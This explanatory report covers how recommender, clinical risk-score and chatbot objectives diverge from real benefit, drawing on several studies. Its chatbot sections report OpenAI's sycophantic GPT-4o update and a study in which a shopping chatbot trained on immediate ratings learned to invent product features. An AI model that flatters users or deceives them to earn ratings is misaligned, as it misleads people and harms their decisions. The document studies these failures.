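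Researchers working with Meta during the 2020 election had found no effect on polarisation from chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post about its results, attributes the difference in results to the algorithms. None of the earlier changes selected posts for being constructive or hostile. The X experiment fits this explanation because it changed only the position or number of hostile posts, but the studies also took place in different years and mostly on different platforms.

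### Why well-being may not have moved

The simplest explanation is that none of the five rankers was meant to improve well-being. Less hostility may have made some people feel better while unwelcome news made others feel worse. A direct test would compare a ranker built to promote what people later say was good for them with both the normal feed and a ranker built to reduce polarisation.

Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also had little exposure to the changed feeds. They spent an average of less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, whereas participants in the X experiment averaged 44 minutes a day on X alone (although half of them spent less than 20). Researchers could test whether more exposure produces larger effects by randomly varying how much of each person's feed they change. Comparing heavy users with light ones would be less convincing, because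 the two groups differ in other ways.

The extension worked only on computers. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so for some people up to 70% of what they saw may have been unaltered. If only 30% was altered for everyone and effects are proportional to exposure, changing the whole feed would reduce polarisation by 0.09 standard deviations instead of 0.027. The interval for well-being would be −0.13 to 0.11, which includes both a worthwhile benefit and a real harm.

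Testing this requires access to people's phones. Members of the team are developing ranking software for Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose among feeds made by others. People who pick a prosocial feed will differ from those who don't, so the researchers would need to randomly assign feeds to volunteers.

Noise is another possible reason, because a single product rarely has much effect on people's answers to broad questions about well-being. In the X experiment, people who answered questions inside the feed reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts. The survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in their emotions. The change may have been too brief to matter, or people may not have remembered it.

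Stray and colleagues also used questions in the feed to ask participants whether the platform made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. They found no effect but had only about 2,300 answers. A better study would collect repeated answers about both momentary feelings and well-being from a much larger sample. If momentary feelings improved and well-being still didn't, the feed's effect on people's lives would probably be small.

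Both experiments changed only the participants' feeds. Their friends kept their normal feeds, and politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker for everyone, because people who are less polarised share less polarising material and people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking. Those writers might also learn to imitate whatever the classifiers reward. A platform could find out which effect is stronger by switching the ranker on for whole communities chosen at random and surveying their members over several months.

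## Objectives for systems that advise a human decision-maker

Unlike a feed, which applies its ranking as soon as someone opens it, a decision-support system gives its prediction to a person, who may ignore it. Its designers therefore have to choose two objectives. The first is the target variable, which is what the model learns to predict. The second is the quality of the decisions people make with the model's help, judged by the outcomes for patients, students or defendants. A hospital can have accurate predictions and still make bad decisions with them, because a prediction affects a patient mainly through the treatment doctors give or withhold in response.

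### A risk score trained on cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complex illnesses, offering dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital.

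The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To measure how this gap affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7%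 to 46.5%.

The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a poor fit does not explain the gap. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other causes, such as transport, time off work, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the effects of all of these.

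The researchers then trained new models, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of those at or above the 97th percentile when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second target was worse for finding expensive patients, as the group it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice for a programme meant partly to save money. But such programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase some other spending, such as on primary care. A third model therefore predicted only the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, which the programme might avoid.

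The new target is still a proxy, because a count of chronic conditions depends partly on diagnosis and can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Even a better model couldn't be expected to reach the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the following year, which a model can only predict. But the experiment does isolate the effect of the target, since the data and training method stayed the same.

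### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Testing the cost score on new patients would not have exposed the fault if the test also used costs. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains this by dividing model-building into two steps. In the measurement step, designers assume a relationship between the outcome they care about, Y*, and a recorded label, Y. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict the outcome as they have chosen to measure it. Ordinary accuracy tests check only the prediction step, because nobody has recorded Y*.

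Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child-welfare software. Designers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. For example, even a perfect forecast of medical costs would underestimate the needs of people who have trouble getting care.

Besides the relationship between Y and Y*, another source of error in many settings is that the decision a model informs also affects the outcome it predicts. When a model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, for example, courts can observe new arrests only among the people they release, which Guerdan and colleagues call the problem of selective labels. A model that estimates the calories in a meal doesn't have this problem, since no decision changes the calories.

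Suppose 100 defendants have identical court records. A judge releases 50 of them after noticing something the records omit, such as a relative who offers them a place to live. Five of those 50 (10%) are arrested again. Of the other 50, 20 (40%) would have been arrested again if released. A model trained on the released defendants estimates the risk for everyone with this record at 10%, when the true average is 25%. If the court relied on the model and released all 100, 25 would be arrested again instead of the predicted 10.

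The model would have been right if the judge had chosen whom to release at random. The error arises because the judge's information affected both the decision and the later outcome, which makes it an unobserved confounder. Guerdan and colleagues note that such information is an advantage when the decision doesn't affect the outcome, since the person can use it to correct the model. It can distort the model's training data when the decision does affect the outcome.

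One way to estimate missing outcomes is to use differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would detain, so the lenient judge's cases include outcomes for those defendants. This works only if the two judges see similar defendants, and it can't provide outcomes for people whom every judge would detain.

Another remedy is to learn from experts' decisions where outcomes are missing or unreliable. Guerdan and colleagues describe using the experts' decision as the label when experts consistently agree, and the recorded outcome otherwise. Agreement is good evidence if experts reach it through knowledge that isn't in the data, but experts can share a mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that doctors judge Black patients' tolerance of pain differently. A model trained on doctors' ratings of pain could learn this error, and the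 labels would appear more reliable the more consistently doctors made it.

Designers can check a label by training a model on it and testing the model against other outcomes, a method Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. The check is useful, but overall accuracy may hide important differences in which people a model selects. In the hospital study, models trained on cost, avoidable cost and illness all predicted one another's targets reasonably well, yet the share of selected patients who were Black nearly doubled from one target to another. A team would have noticed this only by comparing results by race.

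### Who is at risk and who would benefit

Even a perfect measure of future illness wouldn't identify the patients a programme helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that health systems choose patients by need because they assume that those with the greatest need will benefit the most. Benefit depends on the difference between what would happen to a person with the programme and without it:

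benefit(x) = P(bad outcome without the programme | x) − P(bad outcome with the programme | x),

where x is what the hospital knows about the patient. Risk is only the first term.

Suppose a programme has 100 places and there are three groups of 100 patients. The bad outcome is an emergency admission.

| Group | Admissions without the programme | Admissions with the programme | Admissions prevented |
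|---|---|---|---|
| A: very ill, with few treatment options | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| B: ill, but often misses medication | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| C: mildly ill | 20 | 15 | 5 |

A hospital that selects by risk gives every place to group A and prevents 5 admissions. Selecting by benefit gives the places to group B and prevents 30. A lottery would prevent about 13, so selecting by an accurate risk score does worse here than choosing at random.

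Past treatment can make the score even worse. Suppose that nurses have always enrolled only group B, because they know whom the programme helps. The hospital's records then show 20 admissions per 100 in group B, the same as in group C. A model that ignores past enrolment will rate both groups as low-risk. If the hospital moves the places to group A, admissions there fall from 80 to 75, but those in group B rise from 20 to 50, so the total rises from 120 to 145. Guerdan and colleagues cite research by Coston and colleagues, which found that models trained on observed outcomes underestimate the risk of high-risk people who respond best to treatment.

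Designers need to specify which decision a prediction assumes. For a tutoring programme, the relevant risk is that a student will fail without tutoring, and for bail, it is that a defendant will be arrested again if released. Both risks depend on what an action would cause, and designers can estimate them from past outcomes only if the records contain enough similar people who received each decision.

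Predicting risk is popular because it requires no randomised experiment and is statistically easier than estimating benefit. With 400 similar patients and a risk near 50%, the standard error of an estimated risk is about 2.5 percentage points. To estimate benefit, the hospital could randomly enrol half of the patients and compare the two halves, but the standard error would then be about 5 points. The benefit is also usually smaller than the risk, so the relative error is larger still.

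Risk can also be a good guide to benefit. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk. It will prevent 10 among 100 patients with a 40% risk, but only 2 among 100 patients with an 8% risk, so selecting by risk gives the drug to the patients who benefit most. The assumption that the drug prevents the same proportion at every level of risk is plausible for cholesterol-lowering drugs, but much less plausible for programmes that depend on a patient's ability to change something. A small randomised trial that includes people at different levels of risk can help a hospital decide whether the assumption holds. The discount experiment at *The Boston Globe* went further and selected subscribers by the discount's estimated effect on revenue, using a surrogate index in place of later payments.

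### Predictions that confirm themselves

Once doctors act on a forecast, they can make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that the resulting harm may then improve the model's score on the usual test of accuracy. In its example, a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only those with a good prognosis. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

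Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. When the hospital adopts the model and stops treating fast-growing tumours, the number of survivors falls from 100 to 80. But the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, so the model predicts more accurately who will survive.

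Hospitals often measure this ability, called discrimination, by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, counting ties as half. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The table adds a second invented case. A hospital starts giving 100 patients with a 30% risk of a heart attack a preventive drug that halves their risk, and gives nothing to 100 others with a 10% risk.

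| | Outcome before | Outcome after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy withdrawn from patients with a poor prognosis | 100 survive | 80 survive | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Drug given to patients at high risk | 40 heart attacks | 25 heart attacks | 0.66 | 0.56 |

A hospital that judged the models by AUC would keep the harmful one and might withdraw the beneficial one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that an analyst can often tell harmful models from beneficial ones by considering the change in AUC, whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a previous policy that never varied, so this rule may not work in an ordinary hospital, where doctors already treat similar patients differently. In simulations with realistic effects, the AUC of harmful models sometimes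 rose by more than 0.1, about as much as in the radiotherapy example.

Another common test is calibration, which checks whether, for example, 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has had no effect on outcomes. Either doctors treat everyone as before, or they have changed treatment only for patients for whom the change makes no difference. The result applies to models meant to change treatment, so a hospital could still use a calibrated forecast to plan how many beds it will need.

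Checking calibration would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. The drug's benefit would also show up as a calibration error, so a team that corrects every such error by retraining the model could miss the information it needs. In the radiotherapy example, retraining would lower predicted survival for patients with fast-growing tumours to 20%, which would seem to justify withholding treatment from them.

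The danger is greatest when a bad forecast leads doctors to withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. If doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct. If they do this for every patient with a certain test result, all of those patients will die, whether 95% or only 60% would have died with continued treatment. The hospital therefore can't tell from its records whether the test is good or poor.

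*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with a machine that oxygenates the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. A hospital might refuse this treatment to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%, including some patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology later improved enough to save such patients, a hospital that followed the model rigidly would not find out.

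Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, argues that a prediction can matter morally even when the patient would have died anyway, because it changes how the patient dies. A family may care whether a relative died of an injury or after doctors withdrew treatment. A measure that records only survival can't represent this difference.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. This could stop a model from reinforcing its own errors, but it leaves less data to train on. The patients whom doctors treated despite the forecast may also have had better prospects for reasons nobody recorded, which brings back the selective labels problem.

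Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing models by their effect on patients. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers have access to the model, then compare average outcomes for all patients of those with and without access. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced gives weaker evidence, because other treatments may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues read American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI as focused on monitoring predictive performance, which would not detect the harm in the radiotherapy example.

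### Rewarding survival in sepsis

A designer could try to avoid the gap between prediction and benefit by training a system to recommend treatments and rewarding it for the patient's eventual outcome. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues described in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give these patients.

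The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning on records of past patients. Its reward came at the end and was positive if the patient survived 90 days and negative if the patient died. Ninety-day survival is a much better target than blood pressure, which can improve under a treatment that harms the patient, as irregular heartbeats did in the CAST trial. Few people would dispute that 90-day survival matters, though it does not measure disability or quality of life.

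Critics objected that sparse outcomes and confounded records could mislead such a system. Outcomes are sparse because many treatment decisions lead to a single result for each patient. With a decision every four hours, three days of treatment involve 18 decisions. If the patient dies, the record doesn't show which of them, if any, was a mistake.

Sparse outcomes also make the advice hard to evaluate. The most direct evidence comes from patients whose doctors gave the recommended dose every time. If doctors agree with the system on half of all decisions, and each decision is independent, they will follow it in all 18 decisions for only one in about 262,000 patients. With 90% agreement, they will do so for about 15% of patients. Records therefore provide less evidence about advice the more it departs from current practice. Analysts can also learn from patients whose doctors followed only some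 of the advice, but this requires further assumptions.

A designer could reward intermediate signs, such as blood pressure, to provide more frequent feedback, but this would bring back a questionable proxy. Rewarding changes in predicted survival, in addition to the final outcome, would avoid that problem. Neither option helps if the records are misleading about what the treatments do.

Confounding can make a helpful treatment look harmful because doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, often for reasons that are not recorded. Suppose that half of the patients who look alike in the records are severely ill, and that a vasopressor raises the survival rate from 40% to 50% for them and from 80% to 90% for the rest. Doctors give it to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the others. Then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of treated patients survive, compared with 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72%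 of untreated patients. The drug improves every patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but in the records it appears to reduce it by 14. A system trained on these records to maximise survival would recommend withholding the drug.

Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses matching the system's recommendations. Confounding could also explain this, because doctors may give typical doses to patients who are recovering as expected and depart from them when someone deteriorates. A system that recommended typical doses would then appear to save lives. The researchers adjusted for the patient's recorded condition, but they couldn't adjust for factors that weren't recorded. Guerdan and colleagues make the same point about confounding in general, although their framework doesn't cover sequences of decisions.

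A randomised trial would show whether the advice works, but it would have to be large. If 20% of patients die under ordinary care and the system reduces this to 18%, researchers would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomised by hospital. Doctors can reject a dangerous dose during such a trial, a safeguard that an agent acting alone would not have. But if they reject most of the unusual advice, the trial will provide little information about whether that advice works.

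### Judging the human and the system together

The case for keeping a person in charge assumes that people can recognise a model's mistakes. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, an algorithm scored patients for a care programme, and doctors made the final decision for most of them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected little of the score's bias, if any. Administrative rules and patients' circumstances also affected enrolment, so the figures don't show whether doctors deferred to the score or lacked the opportunity to override it.

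*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which people usually did better with AI assistance than without it, but people and AI together rarely did better than whichever of the two was better alone. It argues that developers should evaluate how well people and the AI perform together, and that a slightly less accurate model may lead to better decisions if people understand when to trust it.

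A less accurate model can lead to better decisions if it indicates when it is uncertain. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients with the help of one of two models. The first is right in 90 cases but doesn't indicate when it might be wrong, so she follows it every time and gets 90 right. The second is right in only 85 cases but marks 25 as uncertain. It is right in 73 of the other 75 and in 12 of the uncertain ones. She follows it when it is confident and makes her own diagnosis in the 25 uncertain cases, where she is right 20 times, so she gets 93 right in total.

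| How the doctor uses the second model | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows it when confident, decides the uncertain cases herself | 93 |
| Does the same after losing some of her skill | 87 |
| Follows it every time | 85 |

If she over-relies on the second model by following it every time, she does worse than with the first. The second model also loses its advantage if years of following advice reduce her own accuracy in the uncertain cases from 20 to 14. Turchi and colleagues list over-reliance as one way expertise can decline, and they want evaluations to include whether a system preserves people's skills and their freedom to disagree with it. A short experiment would measure the first result in the table but not the second.

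Joint accuracy is also misleading when the target is faulty. If a hospital counts a decision as correct when it selects a patient who later proves expensive, a doctor who enrols a very sick patient with low predicted costs will appear to have made an error. Training her to agree with the model, or training the model to take over cases where she "errs", would remove the correction the hospital needs. Guerdan and colleagues examined five methods for combining human decisions with a model's predictions and found that all of them treat the recorded label as the true outcome. They also reviewed experiments with human subjects and found that few examined problems with the target. Many of these experiments use tasks with a known answer that no decision can change, such as estimating the nutritional content of food, so their results may not apply to medicine or bail.

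A hospital can include people's skill in the objective. Suppose that showing doctors a recommendation makes them right in 90% of assisted cases but leaves them right in only 70% of the cases they later face alone. Showing them an explanation without a recommendation gives 84% and 80%. If f is the share of cases that doctors handle alone, the explanation gives better results overall when

84(1 − f) + 80f > 90(1 − f) + 70f,

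which means that f must be more than 37.5%. A hospital where doctors always have the system might reasonably choose the recommendation. One that trains junior doctors for work elsewhere should count the decisions they will make there, which its own records don't include.

In 2024, Buçinca and colleagues tested whether a system could learn to serve such goals. They used reinforcement learning on records of earlier interactions to decide what kind of help to show each person on each task, such as a recommendation or only an explanation. Some versions were trained to make the person's decisions more accurate, and others to help the person learn about the task. The first group led to more accurate decisions than other kinds of AI support did, and some of those decisions were better than either the person's or the AI's alone. The second group improved learning only in some conditions.

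Learning may be harder to improve because a single hint adds little to what someone knows, while a recommendation can change their next answer immediately. The experiments were also short, so they can't show whether a doctor would keep her skill over years of assisted work. To find out, a hospital would have to test its doctors periodically without the system, on cases where the hospital later learned the right answer.

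## Chatbots: from rating an answer to how the user fares later

A chatbot's reply is advice, because the person who reads it decides what to do. Someone who asks whether to confront a colleague can ignore the answer, much as a doctor can ignore a risk score. But many people consult a chatbot every day, and over months its replies can change what they practise, whom they talk to and how they feel. Nobody decides on that cumulative effect, so chatbots fall between tools that advise and agents that act.

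*Position* gives the example of a user who repeatedly asks about ambiguous romantic signals and is told each time that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is reasonable, but over several weeks the replies may keep the user from looking at the situation honestly. An annotator who sees only one reply has no reason to rate it poorly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

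OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company still considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

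Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the main signal gives 0.8 to a reply that corrects the user and 0.6 to one that agrees, while two new signals each give 0.5 to the correction and 0.9 to the agreement.

| Weights | Reply that corrects | Reply that agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One new signal at 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Both new signals at 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

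A team that tested each new signal alone would find that the model still corrects people, but training with both signals favours agreement. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs data may have mattered more or less than the other changes.

Before a release, OpenAI tests the model on fixed sets of questions, has experienced staff talk to it, checks its safety and runs a small A/B test. The update did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

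The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence used in training. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful.

Averages can also hide a serious harm to a few people. Suppose an update lowers the welfare of one user in 200 by one standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. Average welfare falls by 0.005 standard deviations, and a company would need about 630,000 survey answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Testers who look for the harmful behaviour directly can find it in far fewer conversations.

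OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let interested users try some updates before launch. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had written that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The commitment to block launches is easier to act on because sycophancy shows up in a model's replies within minutes, whereas OpenAI has to find a way to measure long-term satisfaction before it can give it weight.

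### Usefulness and return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes a return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. It was also working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

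According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, found that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In the A/B tests before the April update, one version won because its users came back more often. Management released it although the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic. In October 2025, OpenAI was aiming to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

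The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI says it tracks return visits. They differ on how much weight those visits seem to get when they conflict with other evidence. If the reporting is right, judging the April update over a longer horizon would not have stopped it, because it did better on both thumbs ratings and return visits. Someone may come back only because yesterday's reassurance has worn off. OpenAI's other criterion, whether people did what they came for, is closer to a measure of welfare, but it requires asking them, preferably after they have acted on the answer.

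The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how often the chatbot causes a crisis, or whether those people would have had one anyway. They do show what the metrics leave out, because someone who talks to the chatbot every day for weeks scores well on return rate even if their delusions are getting worse.

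### Practice scores and exam scores

The clearest evidence that immediate and later benefit can diverge comes from a field experiment on high-school mathematics, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the design. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions. One group practised without AI. A second had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had "GPT Tutor", which had guardrails meant to protect learning. Afterwards, everyone took an exam without AI.

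The practice figures below come from Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles. The exam results also appear in a short summary of the experiment by Bastani and colleagues.

| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

These are relative differences. If students without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, those who had used GPT Base averaged about 50.

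GPT Base is a real case of the surrogate paradox and resembles the invented tutoring tool that raised completion by supplying answers. A practice score normally shows what a student can do. When a chatbot helps, the score shows what the two can do together, but the exam tests only the student. GPT Tutor's practice scores were misleading in a different way, because its students scored more than twice as high in practice but did not do measurably better in the exam. A developer choosing between the two products by practice scores would have picked the better one, but would have been wrong to think that either taught more than ordinary practice.

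According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned. A satisfaction rating at the end of each session would therefore have overstated their learning, as the practice score did.

Four sessions at one school can't show how large the loss would be after a year, or whether students would learn to use the tool better. The tool's design also matters. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, found that AI could help students regulate their own learning when its rules barred it from giving answers and directed it towards strategy and reflection.

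### A month of daily conversations

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of how chatbots affect people's emotional lives. In the first, OpenAI used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional engagement in nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, and surveyed some of the users. The vast majority of conversations showed no such signs. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group, who were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

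The second was a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged over 300,000 messages with it, about 11 per person per day. The researchers varied the mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

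The more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less dependence and less problematic use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. Across the trial, people who used the chatbot longer each day had worse outcomes.

The last result is only a correlation, because the participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more, or heavy use may displace time with friends. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it. It may also have missed modest effects. With about 327 people using each version, a simple comparison between two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. That is several times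 larger than the effects researchers have found from changing social media feeds.

If heavy users tend to be lonelier, whatever the reason, a company that treats return visits as a sign of usefulness will count some of its loneliest users as the best served. But to decide whether to discourage heavy use, the company needs to know whether that use makes people lonelier. It could test this by prompting a random half of its heavy users to take breaks and comparing the two halves a few months later.

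Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers proposed such prompts after the study. Some people at the company thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months. OpenAI introduced gentle break reminders in August 2025.

### Rating advice after its consequences

An annotator who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot's words influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that standard RLHF therefore rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, collects the rating only after the rater has seen a simulated outcome.

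Let s be the true state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and z the user's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they buy. Let U(s, z) be how well the user can then expect to fare. The two kinds of rating estimate different averages:

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a simulator.

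A chatbot can raise the foresight value by persuading the user that the television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. This doesn't raise the hindsight value, as long as the simulator has no access to the conversation, because the simulated television still lacks 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants. In each scenario, a customer with a particular requirement could buy one of three products or nothing, and had to ask the chatbot about the products' features. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and supplied the ratings. The researchers scored each decision by its true utility: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable one, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 therefore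 scored 0.8.

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight ratings instead, both satisfaction and utility rose.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, with half using each. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

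| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company comparing the chatbots by satisfaction at the end of a conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The first chatbot's customers did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

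This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter, but shopping is an easy case. The researchers assigned each participant a requirement, and one fact determined whether the product met it. A person who asks whether to leave a job has no such requirement, and nobody can reliably simulate the next two years of their life. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

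They also argue that a simulator's errors give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, since nothing the chatbot says can change those errors. The chatbot can't change the simulated facts, but it still influences what the user does. If the simulator overestimates how well people fare after leaving their jobs, training will reward a chatbot for encouraging users to leave, even if it never says anything false.

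### Rewarding a whole conversation

A developer can also lengthen the horizon by judging a reply by where the conversation goes. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, point out that rewards for single replies discourage a chatbot from asking questions, because a question answers nothing by itself. Their method has a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The reward for a reply is then

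reward = average of [task success − length penalty + judge's score] over the simulated continuations.

Task success compares the final result with a known good one, such as the correct solution to a problem. The length penalty counts the text the user has to read and write, and another language model judges how engaging the conversation was. In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. One reply supplies code that makes several unrequested changes to the text, and another asks what the user wants. The first reply gets a higher helpfulness rating, but the second gets a higher conversation-level reward because the user's answer leads to working code.

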